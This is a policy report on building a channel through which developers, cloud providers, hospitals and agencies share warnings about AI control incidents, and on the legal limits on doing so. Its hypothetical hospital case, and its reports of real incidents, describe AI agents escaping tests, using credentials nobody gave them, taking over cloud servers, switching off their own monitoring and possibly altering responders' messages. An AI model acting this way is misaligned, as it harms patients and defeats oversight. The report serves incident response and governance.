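Michael, who wrote the memo, is also designing the system that developers will use to report incidents to the government. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court considered earlier cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, even though Anthropic had since resolved those cases. A developer's lawyers could reasonably fear that a candid incident report would end up in a similar memo.

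However, the government and Anthropic stayed in contact despite the dispute. The California court noted in August that officials were discussing collaboration on Anthropic's Mythos model. In October, days before it asked for the rehearing, the company told the State Department and the White House task force about its unwanted visa applications. The remaining designation restricts the use of Claude in Pentagon work but does not stop CISA from communicating with the company.

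Therefore, a developer in Anthropic's position could probably get an answer from a government channel, but it could not be sure how officials would later use what it told them. It might still call but leave out the details that would help responders most.

### How independent is the US AI centre?

The channel may also need technical advice from CAISI, NIST's AI centre, but critics doubt its independence. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A director who had come from Anthropic lost the job within days in April, and some officials thought the government's feud with the company was the reason.

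The administration then planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the head of the science office, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports critics' worries that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, adds that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and overshadows privacy and consumer protection.

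Supporters of the move hope it will bring the centre more prominence and more money. A White House official also said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Direct access to senior officials might shorten delays in an emergency. News of the Medicare breach took nine days to get from an inbox to Australia's prime minister.

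But the hospital group also needs to know that nobody has softened a warning to protect a favoured company or exaggerated one to punish a company out of favour. CAISSI could advise the channel, provided its technical findings reach the affected members and the White House at the same time.

An independent host with CISA officers on its duty roster seems the best compromise. Companies and government could both fund it, with no payer providing more than, say, a quarter of the budget. The rules could require the host to pass any report of danger to life to the responsible agency within 15 minutes, to stop a developer from using the host to keep bad news from officials. Such a body would take time to set up, and for now CISA is the only realistic host in the US.

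### Who gets in

Before admitting an organisation, the host would check that it legally exists, that its duty officers work there and can authorise what it promises to do, and that it can keep messages secure. The host would also call unannounced at night to test whether anyone answers.

| Applicant | What it can contribute | Complication | Possible terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum | Control over their own agents | Small companies may lack night staff | Full membership, with fees based on revenue |
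| Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download | Knowledge of how the model behaves | They can't stop copies that other people run | Full membership, but other members handle the stopping |
| Cloud providers | Logs, and the power to cancel credentials and stop programs | Some also develop AI | Separate duty officers for the cloud and AI businesses |
| Affected organisations | Evidence of harm, and control over their own systems | Most will never have heard of the channel | Free guest access to their own incident |
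| Outside researchers | Early warnings and specialist skills | They may want to publish | Anyone can report; access by invitation for a specific task |
| Foreign companies | Control over agents and systems abroad | Sanctions, export rules or pressure from their governments | Access to incidents that involve them, through their national cyber agency if necessary |

The first row already matters because Nvidia and SpaceX signed the September safety accord but do not take part in the Forum's pilot. Existing members should not be able to veto a competitor that passes the checks.

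With an open-weight model, the developer may not know who is running the agent. The cloud provider whose machines it runs on is best placed to stop it, and the platforms that distribute the model are best placed to stop new copies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could also keep records and check whether customers follow the rules.

Researchers need a way to report dangers to the channel because they sometimes find them before developers do. In 2023, academic researchers discovered a class of attacks that worked on many language models. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that each developer set up clear procedures for such reports, and the channel could take those that concern several developers.

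### Suspension and appeal

The host's duty officer should be able to immediately block a single account if someone appears to have stolen it. Suspending a whole organisation is more serious, because its victims may lose their only source of information. The rules could require approval from two other members for a suspension of up to 72 hours. The suspended organisation would still send and receive urgent safety warnings.

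The two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon could act against Anthropic first and hear its objections later. A channel could let its host do this only for short suspensions. Before removing a member permanently, the host would give written reasons and time to reply. A panel that excluded the member's competitors and any agency in dispute with the member would hear appeals within ten working days.

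A member could be removed for leaking information, lying about an incident or repeatedly failing to answer, but not for criticising a government or refusing its contract.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Members also need a quick way to mark how widely information may be shared. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains the standard labels in its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. Version 2.0 has four labels, one of which has a stricter form. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage* lists the same set.

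| Label | Who may receive the information | Example from the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, or the people in the meeting | A suspicion that an employee leaked the credential |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | How the agent escaped from its test |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | The last characters of the credential's ID |
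| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Signs of intrusion that other hospitals can look for |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to patients to phone before travelling |

The sender chooses the label and can add restrictions. Anyone who wants to share the information more widely needs the sender's explicit permission.

A mixed group could easily misunderstand the labels. FIRST allows an "organization" to be as broad as all the members of an information-sharing body, so a hospital could keep an AMBER+STRICT message among its own staff while a developer passed the same message to the whole channel. If nobody defines the "community" for TLP:GREEN, recipients should assume it means everyone in cybersecurity and defence.

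TLP:AMBER covers clients, whom FIRST defines as those who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation. A cloud provider's ordinary customers may not qualify. On a literal reading, an outside company that provides security for the hospital doesn't qualify either, although the hospital may be unable to act without it. The sender can avoid this by adding a line such as "You may share this with your security contractor and with customers whose systems the credential opens."

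TLP:RED can cause trouble at a shift change, because the night officer is not allowed to brief the day officer without permission. The channel's rules could avoid this by defining the recipient as the duty post instead of the individual officer.

### Who sees what in the hospital case

A label limits onward sharing but doesn't determine who should receive the information initially. The table below shows who should receive it in the hospital case. Members could agree on a general version beforehand and adjust it during an incident.

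| | Developer | Cloud provider | Hospital group | CISA | Law enforcement | Health authority | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical evidence | Its own logs, and others' findings about its agent | Credential ID, network addresses and times | Every command sent to its systems | Whatever helps to find other victims | Preserved copies, on lawful request | A short summary | Warning signs, without victims' names |
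| Patient data | A sealed transcript | None | All of its own | None | Only through legal process | Number of patients and type of care at risk | None |
| Model details | All | Version, and whether it runs on the provider's machines | Whether the agent is stopped, cut off or contained | Version, permissions and number of similar agents | On lawful request | None | The type of failure, but no trade secrets |
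| Public advice | Checks technical accuracy | Checks advice to its customers | Approves advice to its patients | Publishes security advice | Sees drafts that could affect an investigation | Publishes health advice | Receives it on publication |

Since the agent's transcript may contain patients' names, the developer's software could hide them automatically and seal the original transcript. Opening the original would require approval from both the hospital group and the host.

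Other developers receive less information than CISA because they compete with the company concerned, but they still need enough to recognise the same failure in their own tests.

### Limits on use, and what to do when they get in the way

FIRST did not design the labels to set rules on encryption, handling or licensing, or to override freedom-of-information laws. Members therefore need separate terms on what recipients may do with information and how long they may keep it. FIRST's *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* describes how one organisation can write these terms and store them at a web address, which senders and recipients can then refer to instead of negotiating new terms each time.

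The Frontier Model Forum's nine permitted uses are a starting point, but the channel also has to let members warn victims. Its terms could permit any use needed to contain the incident, protect systems or help people at risk, and forbid using the information to win customers or train commercial models. The host could remove guests' access at stand-down and require recipients to delete patient data 30 days later, unless a court or an investigation needs it. Technical evidence is less sensitive and more useful for later research, so members might keep it for two years.

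An access log would record who opened each item, when and why. The host should store the log where the people it covers can't edit it, and have someone review it every month. The reviewer might find, for example, that a developer's sales manager had opened a report on a rival's failure, which the rival would want to know.

Strict rules can also endanger patients. Suppose the hospital's own log is incomplete, and only the sealed transcript shows whose operation the agent cancelled. The host has approved opening it, but the hospital's duty officer isn't answering. An emergency override would let the host's officer open the relevant lines without the hospital's approval after typing a reason. The software would notify the hospital and the developer immediately and end the access after an hour.

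Someone who was not involved that night would review the decision within five working days. Officers who made an honest and reasonable choice should face no penalty, or they may hesitate when a patient needs help. A member that uses the override every week probably has badly designed access rules.

### Keeping the conversation private

In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control over a cluster of the company's cloud servers. If responders had been discussing the incident on those servers, the agents might have been able to read the messages. Responders therefore need to communicate out-of-band, on systems separate from those that may be compromised or out of service.

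In the hospital case, that means the channel should not run on the cloud provider's machines or use the developer's ordinary login system. Duty officers could keep a separate phone or laptop for it, with accounts that no administrator at their own company can reset.

End-to-end encryption also protects messages if someone breaks into the server, because the sender's device scrambles each message and only the recipients' devices can unscramble it. It doesn't help if an intruder controls one of those devices or if someone adds an impostor to the conversation. Encryption also prevents the host from reading the messages, so the host's duty officer should join every conversation as a named participant and keep the record.

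### Is the caller genuine?

AI can now imitate a colleague's voice, so a familiar voice is weak evidence of who is calling. The engineer's first message asks the recipients to call back on a number from the members' directory, which stops an impostor who can only make calls or send emails. Members could also give duty officers physical security keys, small devices that confirm the holder's identity at login.

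An impostor might start by trying to change a contact number in the directory. The host should confirm any new number through the old one and with a second person at the organisation. The new number could take effect after 24 hours, or sooner if the host has confirmed the officer's identity in person or by another trusted route.

If the hospital group is not a member, its duty officer has no directory to check. The officer could look up CISA's public number independently and ask to be connected to the host, but this works only if CISA's night staff know about the channel. In the meantime, the officer should not give the caller a password or remote access. Hospital staff can start saving the audit log and printing the morning's appointments at once, because both are safe even if the call is a hoax.

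### If the network fails

Members should agree on the order in which they will try other routes, and keep the instructions on paper.

1. The encrypted messaging system.
2. Ordinary phone calls, with priority service where members have it.
3. Satellite phones held by the host and the largest members.
4. A person who travels to an agreed meeting place, where distances allow.

If nobody answers on one route within ten minutes, the duty officer tries the next. The routes should not depend on the same supplier, since a messaging app and an internet phone service that share a cloud provider may fail together. Members also have to test the routes, because a satellite phone may turn out to have a flat battery or be locked in a cupboard.

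They should decide beforehand what each of them will do if another stops responding. The cloud provider has agreed to cancel the credential at 03:15. If it loses contact with the hospital at 03:05, it needs to know whether to cancel the credential on schedule or wait for the hospital to finish printing. Since the provider has already blocked the agent's connection, it could wait another 15 minutes, unless it sees the credential in use from somewhere else.

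### Keeping the AI system out

An agent that could read the 02:24 message would learn that the credential will work until 03:15 and that the provider is about to block connections from the test network. It could then use the credential from elsewhere before the deadline, or erase traces that the responders have not yet found. An agent that could alter the message might do more damage. Deleting "Do not" from "Do not wipe or restore the system yet" would turn the warning into an instruction to destroy the evidence. The agent might do this because it treats the responders as an obstacle to finishing its task, even if it has no wish to harm patients.

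An intruder's easiest way into the channel may be through an AI office assistant. Many companies let AI tools summarise emails and meetings, and at an AI developer those tools may use the same model as the agent under investigation. The host should admit only people to the responders' conversations and switch off AI assistants on the responders' devices. Automatic feeds of network addresses can continue on a separate system that carries no discussion.

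Responders will still want AI to help them search millions of log entries. They should give it read-only copies and use a model from a different supplier. Text in the logs could steer that model, for example if the agent wrote instructions for other agents, so a person should check any finding against the original logs before anybody acts on it.

Digital signatures let a recipient's software detect whether anyone has changed a message since the sender signed it. They don't help if the agent controls the sender's device, so the sender should also read out the most important requests by phone. After the incident, the developer should keep the responders' messages out of the training data for new models, because the messages describe how the agent was detected.

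## What limits what a developer can say?

Even on a secure channel, the engineer may want to ask the developer's lawyers before sending the 02:24 message. US law forbids very little of what the message contains. Most of the lawyers' objections would concern risks, such as a lawsuit that quotes the message or a customer complaint about breach of contract. Members can reduce many of these risks by agreeing on terms in advance.

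| Constraint | What it forbids | What it makes risky | Term to agree in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust law | Agreeing with competitors on prices, customers or output | Discussing release dates, or deciding together to withdraw a product | A list of permitted topics; each developer decides for itself whether to pause its agents |
| Trade secrets | Revealing a supplier's or customer's secrets without permission | Revealing the developer's own secrets, which may then lose legal protection | A confidentiality agreement that every member signs |
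| Customer privacy and contracts | Disclosing customers' messages and files, outside certain exceptions | Naming a customer or sharing its records in breach of contract | An emergency clause in customer contracts |
| Legal privilege | Nothing | Passing on lawyers' advice, which opponents in court may then demand | Separate documents for facts and legal advice |
| Securities law | Tipping off selected investors; missing the deadline for announcing a serious cyber incident | Warning a company that owns the developer's shares | A written promise of confidentiality and a ban on trading |
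| Liability | Nothing | Giving a frank account that a plaintiff can quote | A safe harbour in law, and the insurer's consent |

A safe harbour is a legal promise that sharing specified information will not bring specified penalties. A developer's insurer can limit what it says, because liability policies often bar a company from admitting fault without the insurer's permission, and nobody can get that permission in the middle of the night.

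### Warning competitors

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. A developer can safely tell competitors that an agent misused a credential and which warning signs to look for, because this information doesn't concern prices or business plans. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission advised companies that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

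A joint pause is harder to defend. If six developers agreed to withdraw similar agents from sale for a month, a customer could argue that they had conspired to cut output. A safety motive might not be a sufficient defense. An engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. The host should therefore give each developer the same facts and let it decide for itself.

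Trade secrets cause fewer problems in an emergency. A company may reveal its own secrets, but the law protects them only while the company takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential. A confidentiality agreement signed beforehand normally counts. If the hospital group has not signed one, the engineer can still describe what the agent did without explaining how the developer built it.

### Customers' data

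The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when companies that offer communication or storage services to the public may voluntarily disclose their customers' data. In the hospital case, the Act probably doesn't cover the agent's transcript, because the developer was running its own test, but it clearly matters to the cloud provider. The Act might have covered the transcript if a customer had been running the agent, although courts have not fully settled how it applies to conversations with AI models.

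The Act's emergency exception allows, but does not require, a provider to disclose data to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The two cancelled operations could qualify if a delay might seriously harm the patients, but seven cancelled check-ups probably would not.

The exception covers only disclosures to government, which leads to an odd result when the provider finds the stolen credential in another customer's account.

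| What the provider wants to share | With the hospital group, if it is a private company | With CISA |
|---|---|---|
| The other customer's files or messages | Needs consent or another exception | Allowed in an emergency that threatens life or serious injury |
| Login records without any content | Generally allowed | Needs consent, such an emergency or another exception |

The provider can therefore share login records more easily with a hospital than with the agency whose job is to find other victims. It has other exceptions, including one for disclosures needed to protect its own rights or property, but the officer on duty at night shouldn't have to choose among them. Members' lawyers could write a one-page guide to the exceptions.

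Contracts can be stricter than the Act. Many companies promise to keep a customer's identity and records confidential, and a customer can claim damages if they break the promise. Members could add a clause like this to their standard terms:

> If we reasonably believe that an AI agent has misused your account or our systems, we may give emergency responders and affected organisations the technical information they need to limit the harm. We will tell you as soon as it is safe.

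In the United States, a company may generally share personal data unless a particular law or contract forbids it, whereas the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Under the GDPR, companies may also share no more than the purpose requires. Personal data can include an IP address that can be linked to a person, so even a list of addresses to block may need a legal basis.

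The GDPR still leaves room for emergency warnings. It recognises network security as a legitimate interest and allows disclosures that protect someone's life, although health records face extra conditions. It also requires some disclosures. For example, a European hospital would normally have to tell its regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours (the European Commission proposed 96 hours in 2025). Before an incident, European members should record the legal basis for sharing data, which data they may share and when it must be deleted, and work out how they can lawfully send data to the United States.

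### Keeping facts and legal advice apart

Legal privilege lets a company keep confidential discussions with its lawyers out of court, but it does not cover the underlying facts. For example, a developer may have to disclose in a lawsuit when an AI agent logged in, no matter who recorded the time. A lawyer's opinion that the developer was negligent is usually privileged, but sharing it with outsiders can end that protection.

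Companies sometimes have their lawyers commission the technical investigation, hoping to make the whole report privileged. Capital One tried this after a data breach in 2019. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also shared it with regulators and about 50 employees.

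The developer should keep a factual record for responders and a separate file for its lawyers. An engineer can write "The credential still works" in the record and save "We should have cancelled it last month" for the lawyers' file. Sending every message through the lawyers would slow the response and might not keep the facts out of court.

### What changed for Anthropic in November

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it now has to follow the rules for listed companies set by the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Two of those rules affect what it can say during an incident.

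Under rules adopted in 2023, a listed company must publicly report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company can't unreasonably delay that decision. The report must cover the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but can omit technical details that would hamper the response. The company can delay the report if the US Attorney General finds that publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

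The cyber rule covers threats to information systems that the company owns or uses. If an Anthropic agent broke into a hospital's system and did nothing else, Anthropic might not have to file this report. It probably would have to if an agent took over the company's own cloud servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and the effect was material. In either case, Anthropic must not mislead investors, for example by describing an agent's escape as a hypothetical risk after it has happened.

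Regulation FD, the selective-disclosure rule, prohibits companies from giving important unpublished news to favoured investors. It applies mainly when senior officials, or staff who regularly deal with investors, tell market professionals or shareholders who are likely to trade on the news. An engineer on the night shift who warns a hospital is very unlikely to break it. Anthropic would need to take more care when warning Amazon or Google, because both are investors in the company as well as its cloud computing suppliers.

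A confidentiality agreement solves most of this problem, since Regulation FD exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information secret. Anyone who agrees and then trades on the information may be committing insider trading. The host should keep a list of everyone who learns of an incident and tell them not to trade shares of the companies involved until the news is public. These rules don't require Anthropic to wait for its public filing before warning a victim.

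### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("the 2015 Act") to give companies more legal certainty when they warn one another, or the government, about cyber threats. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address an intruder used, and "defensive measures", such as a rule that blocks the address.

Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) and Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describe its main protections:

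- **Permission to share.** The Act applies "notwithstanding any other provisions of law", so a cloud provider could rely on it to send CISA a login record that the Stored Communications Act might otherwise block.
- **Antitrust.** Competitors can exchange qualifying information without breaking antitrust law. The exemption doesn't extend to price-fixing or boycotts.
- **Lawsuits.** People can't sue a company for sharing qualifying information properly, or for monitoring its own systems for security purposes.
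- **Confidentiality.** A company that gives qualifying information to the federal government keeps its legal privilege and trade-secret protection, and the information is exempt from public-records laws.
- **Government use.** Agencies may use the information mainly for cybersecurity. They may also use it for some other purposes, including preventing deaths and prosecuting certain crimes.

Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, notes that the Act gives stronger protection to information sent through designated Homeland Security channels. The Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information, but not from lawsuits over the incident itself. A cloud customer could not sue the provider for properly passing on an indicator, but the hospital group could still sue the developer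 over the cancelled appointments.

#### Is the Act in force?

The 2015 Act was in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December unless Congress renewed it. It had already lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and for a few days around the start of February 2026. Wiley Rein reports that the February renewal applied retroactively, which would have helped anyone who had shared information during the gaps. But an engineer writing at 02:24 on 12 December couldn't count on another retroactive renewal.

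MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and that 35 business associations want the final version to keep that provision. In July the Senate voted 50–46 on opening debate on its own defence bill, short of the 60 votes needed. Senator Rand Paul has separately held up renewal over free-speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The same article quotes industry groups warning that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse is "fundamentally at risk" without the Act.

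Members of a channel should therefore put as many protections as they can into their own contract. The contract can require confidentiality and limit how recipients use information, but it can't create an antitrust exemption or stop outsiders from suing.

### Does an incident without an attacker count?

Congress wrote the 2015 Act with hackers in mind, but in a control incident no adversary has instructed the agent. If the Act required an outside attacker, the developer in the hospital case might have no protection.

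The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. This definition does not specify who or what carries out the action. A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify certain features of a threat, including a way of defeating a security control, a vulnerability, and actual or potential harm.

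The Act is better read as covering the break-in at the hospital, though no court appears to have decided the point. A plaintiff could argue that only a person can make an "effort", or that the developer authorised the agent's work by starting the test. But the hospital group owns the system the agent entered, and it authorised nothing. Only two of the Act's categories, scouting a system and controlling one remotely, use the word "malicious", which suggests that Congress did not mean to require malice for the others.

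Other information about AI agents fits less well.

| Information | Is it a cyber threat indicator? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used a credential that nobody gave it | Probably | It describes a way past a security control |
| The flaw that let the agent out of its test | Very likely | It is a security vulnerability |
| Nine cancelled appointments | Probably | They are harm caused by the incident |
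| The agent's reasoning, and the number of similar agents | Partly | Only what is necessary to describe or identify the threat |
| An agent switched off monitoring of its own behaviour | Unclear | It depends on whether the monitor protected a computer system or only checked the agent's work |
| An agent submitted false forms on a public website | Doubtful | It may have broken the site's rules without threatening its security |
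| An agent made a bad payment from an account it was allowed to use | Doubtful | The harm is financial, and the agent already had access |

The Act therefore covers control incidents that are also cyber incidents, but leaves out many others. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* notes that February's renewal left the definitions unchanged. According to MeriTalk, the House bill would add a definition of AI, but that would not necessarily settle whether a developer's own agent can be a threat. Congress could settle this by adding one sentence stating that a threat may come from an automated system acting without human direction.

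Until then, the channel's form could have a box beside each entry to mark it as a cyber threat indicator. In the 02:24 message, the engineer would tick the boxes for the login and the credential. The members' contract would cover the other entries.

### The advice of 12 November

The White House's Super Intelligence Force discussed the fear of legal trouble at its meeting on 12 November 2026. Accounts differ on what the task force decided.

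| Account | What the task force did | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Official statement, reported by Reuters and carried by CNA | Discussed options for encouraging organisations to disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences | Critical infrastructure operators |
| Geller | Encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action | Companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed |
| Bloomberg, relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk | Advised agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, possibly longer | AI companies, to encourage them to report serious incidents |

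The 12-month figure comes from a US official who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously because the meeting was closed. The official also said that agencies' existing standards for punishing companies after a cyber incident might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information. Semafor had published details of the meeting earlier, according to Shorouk.

The case for leniency depends on who would benefit. Fining a hospital would achieve little if it had sensible defences and an AI agent defeated them with a method nobody had seen before. That argument doesn't apply to the agent's developer. Developers may have a separate claim to leniency because their reports can protect others, but then the leniency should depend on prompt reporting. It is unclear whether the advice includes that condition.

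The advice that agencies hold back also gives developers weak protection, because it changes no law and an agency could ignore it or change its mind. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump* (2026) adds that the official statement does not explain whether the relief would replace or extend the 2015 Act, or whether reporting would be voluntary. A developer that disclosed a serious failure in month 11 could not be sure how regulators would treat that developer in month 13.

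The administration had taken a harder line before November. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that there would be no liability exemptions for AI labs (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). In October, the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, told developers whose products hack websites, "you are responsible", according to MeriTalk. Bloomberg described the November advice as a shift from threats to incentives.

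### Would a safe harbour protect negligent developers?

Supporters of a safe harbour argue that the public gains more from an early warning than from a fine. If the developer's lawyers spend six hours removing anything a regulator might quote, the warning arrives after the clinics open. The 2015 Act offers some support for this argument. CNAS credits it with leading companies to share intelligence they would previously have kept to themselves, and Wiley Rein argues that it strengthened the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telecoms companies. Both judgements are plausible, but neither is backed by a measured comparison of sharing with and without the Act.

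Opponents worry that companies will take less care if they expect to escape the consequences. Bessent called companies' liability for "what they build and generate" the best guarantee of safety. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, argues that a Senate bill limiting technology companies' liability is dangerous, partly because it would also weaken enforcement by the states. The bill is about telecoms, but the concern also applies to the task force's advice.

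The objection is strong against a general limit on liability. A developer could run a reckless test, damage a hospital's records and escape a fine because the incident happened in the right 12 months. It is much weaker against a safe harbour that protects only the warning. A reasonable version would have these terms:

- Regulators could not use a prompt, honest warning as evidence when imposing a fine.
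- They could still use logs and testimony that they obtained independently.
- Victims could still claim compensation.
- The developer would lose the protection if it lied, hid important facts or knowingly ran an unsafe test.
- It would have to preserve its evidence and keep answering the victims' questions.

In the hospital case, a regulator could not quote the 02:24 message to justify a fine, so the developer would have less reason to delay sending it. The regulator could still obtain the developer's logs and fine it for negligence if they showed that managers had ignored three earlier escapes.

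A regulator that reads the warning inevitably learns which logs to request, so lawyers might argue that the whole case came from the protected message. The law should state clearly that the protection covers only the message, not everything an investigator later finds. Broader protection, which developers would prefer, would make it too easy to keep evidence out of a case by reporting it.

### A state lawsuit that federal advice cannot stop

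On 16 November, four days after the task force met, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

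California is suing OpenAI on two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

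The task force's advice can't stop this suit. It is addressed to government agencies, whereas a state attorney general enforces state law in a state court. The advice also does not bind Hugging Face or anyone else who wants to sue. The 2015 Act would probably not help OpenAI either. It protects qualifying information that a company shares for cybersecurity purposes, but California is challenging how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public about them.

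The suit also shows why developers' lawyers worry about candour. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Bonta now cites that figure against it. The complaint also uses OpenAI's published account of agents that disabled their monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that it is better not to count how often the company loses control of its agents.

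That would be a mistake, because the complaint also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. Silence would not have hidden the Hugging Face break-in, since the victim discovered it. The penalties for the 80 incidents could also be modest. They would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500) if a court counted each incident as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, although it could count violations differently. The orders and the surrender of profits could cost OpenAI far more, and they depend mainly on its conduct.

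A contract between members of a channel cannot protect them from such a suit. Members could ask state attorneys general to publish a policy on how their offices will treat prompt warnings. Congress could go further and make a narrow safe harbour binding on the states, but EPIC's objection to weakening state enforcement would then apply more strongly.

### Why six developers might all stay silent

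Even with good legal terms, a developer may prefer to receive warnings without sending any. Suppose six developers each have one useful piece of information. A developer that shares its information loses 3, through staff time, embarrassment and legal risk, and each of the other five gains 2.

If all six share, each receives 10 from the others and loses 3 by sharing, for a net gain of 7. But a developer that stays silent while the others share gets the full 10. If nobody else shares, staying silent yields 0 and sharing yields −3. Each developer is therefore better off by 3 if it stays silent, whatever the others do. In a single round, nobody shares and all six get 0.

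Repeated interaction can change this. Suppose the developers interact over many rounds and permanently exclude anyone who fails to share. A developer that withholds gains 10 once and nothing afterward, while one that keeps sharing gains 7 every round. If a developer values each round at a fraction *d* of the round before, sharing is worth 7 ÷ (1 − *d*) in total. This is at least 10 when *d* is 0.3 or more, so cooperation can hold above that threshold. A developer that expects to go bankrupt or leave the market may value future rounds less than that.

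The example assumes that all six developers stand to lose and gain the same amounts and that they choose at the same time. It also assumes that everyone can see after each round who withheld information, that no developer knows which round will be the last, and that the others carry out the exclusion, which leaves the excluded developer with nothing from the channel. Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold considerably.

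| Change to the example | Minimum value of the next round, as a share of the present one |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Better legal terms cut the cost of sharing from 3 to 1 | 10% |
| Exclusion lasts for only one round | 43% |
| The others notice withholding half the time | 46% |
| An excluded developer still gets urgent warnings worth half the usual benefit | 60% |
| The others notice withholding one time in ten | 81% |

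The biggest difficulty is detecting when a developer keeps an incident secret. Most control incidents happen inside a developer's own systems, so the other members may never learn of them. Outside auditors could help if the channel's rules let them compare a developer's internal incident log with the warnings it sent.

Permanent exclusion also has drawbacks. If the group expels one developer, the remaining five each gain 5 a round instead of 7, so they would be tempted to forgive it. The expelled company could complain of a boycott, and the 2015 Act does not permit boycotts. Cutting it off from urgent warnings could also endanger hospitals and other outsiders, whose losses are not counted in the example. A short suspension from routine reports would be safer, though a weaker threat.

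A legal duty to report would work even in a single round if the expected penalty for concealment exceeded the cost of sharing. If regulators discovered one in four concealed incidents, the fine would have to exceed 12 (3 ÷ 0.25). A safe harbour that cut the cost of sharing from 3 to 1 would lower that threshold to 4.

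## What limits what a public agency can say and do?

A developer may generally do anything that no law or contract forbids, but the CISA officer who receives a copy of the 02:24 message needs legal authority and money approved by Congress for each step. The officer must also keep a record, which a journalist may later ask to see. These rules exist to prevent abuse, so members should plan for them rather than hope that officials will overlook them during an emergency.

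### Legal powers and the Constitution

CISA can advise the hospital group and look for other victims, but it can't order a private hospital to take its booking system offline. Its emergency directives bind only civilian federal agencies. It also has a narrow subpoena power. If it finds an internet-connected system with a specific security flaw and believes the system is part of critical infrastructure, it can make an internet provider identify the owner so that CISA can warn them.

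The Super Intelligence Force has even less power of its own. It has no statutory authority, although its leaders can use the powers of the agencies they run (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). CISA has a legal mandate to help victims, but it has been absent from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*) that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators as a result.

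Officials can sometimes act without a new law. The White House (2026) described the Gold Eagle clearinghouse as using the government's existing authorities and resources. An arrangement like this can start quickly, but it lasts only as long as the laws it relies on.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies, even if answering is voluntary. The ordinary process includes public comment periods of 60 and 30 days, so if CISA wants members to use the channel's one-page form, it should get the form approved well before an incident.

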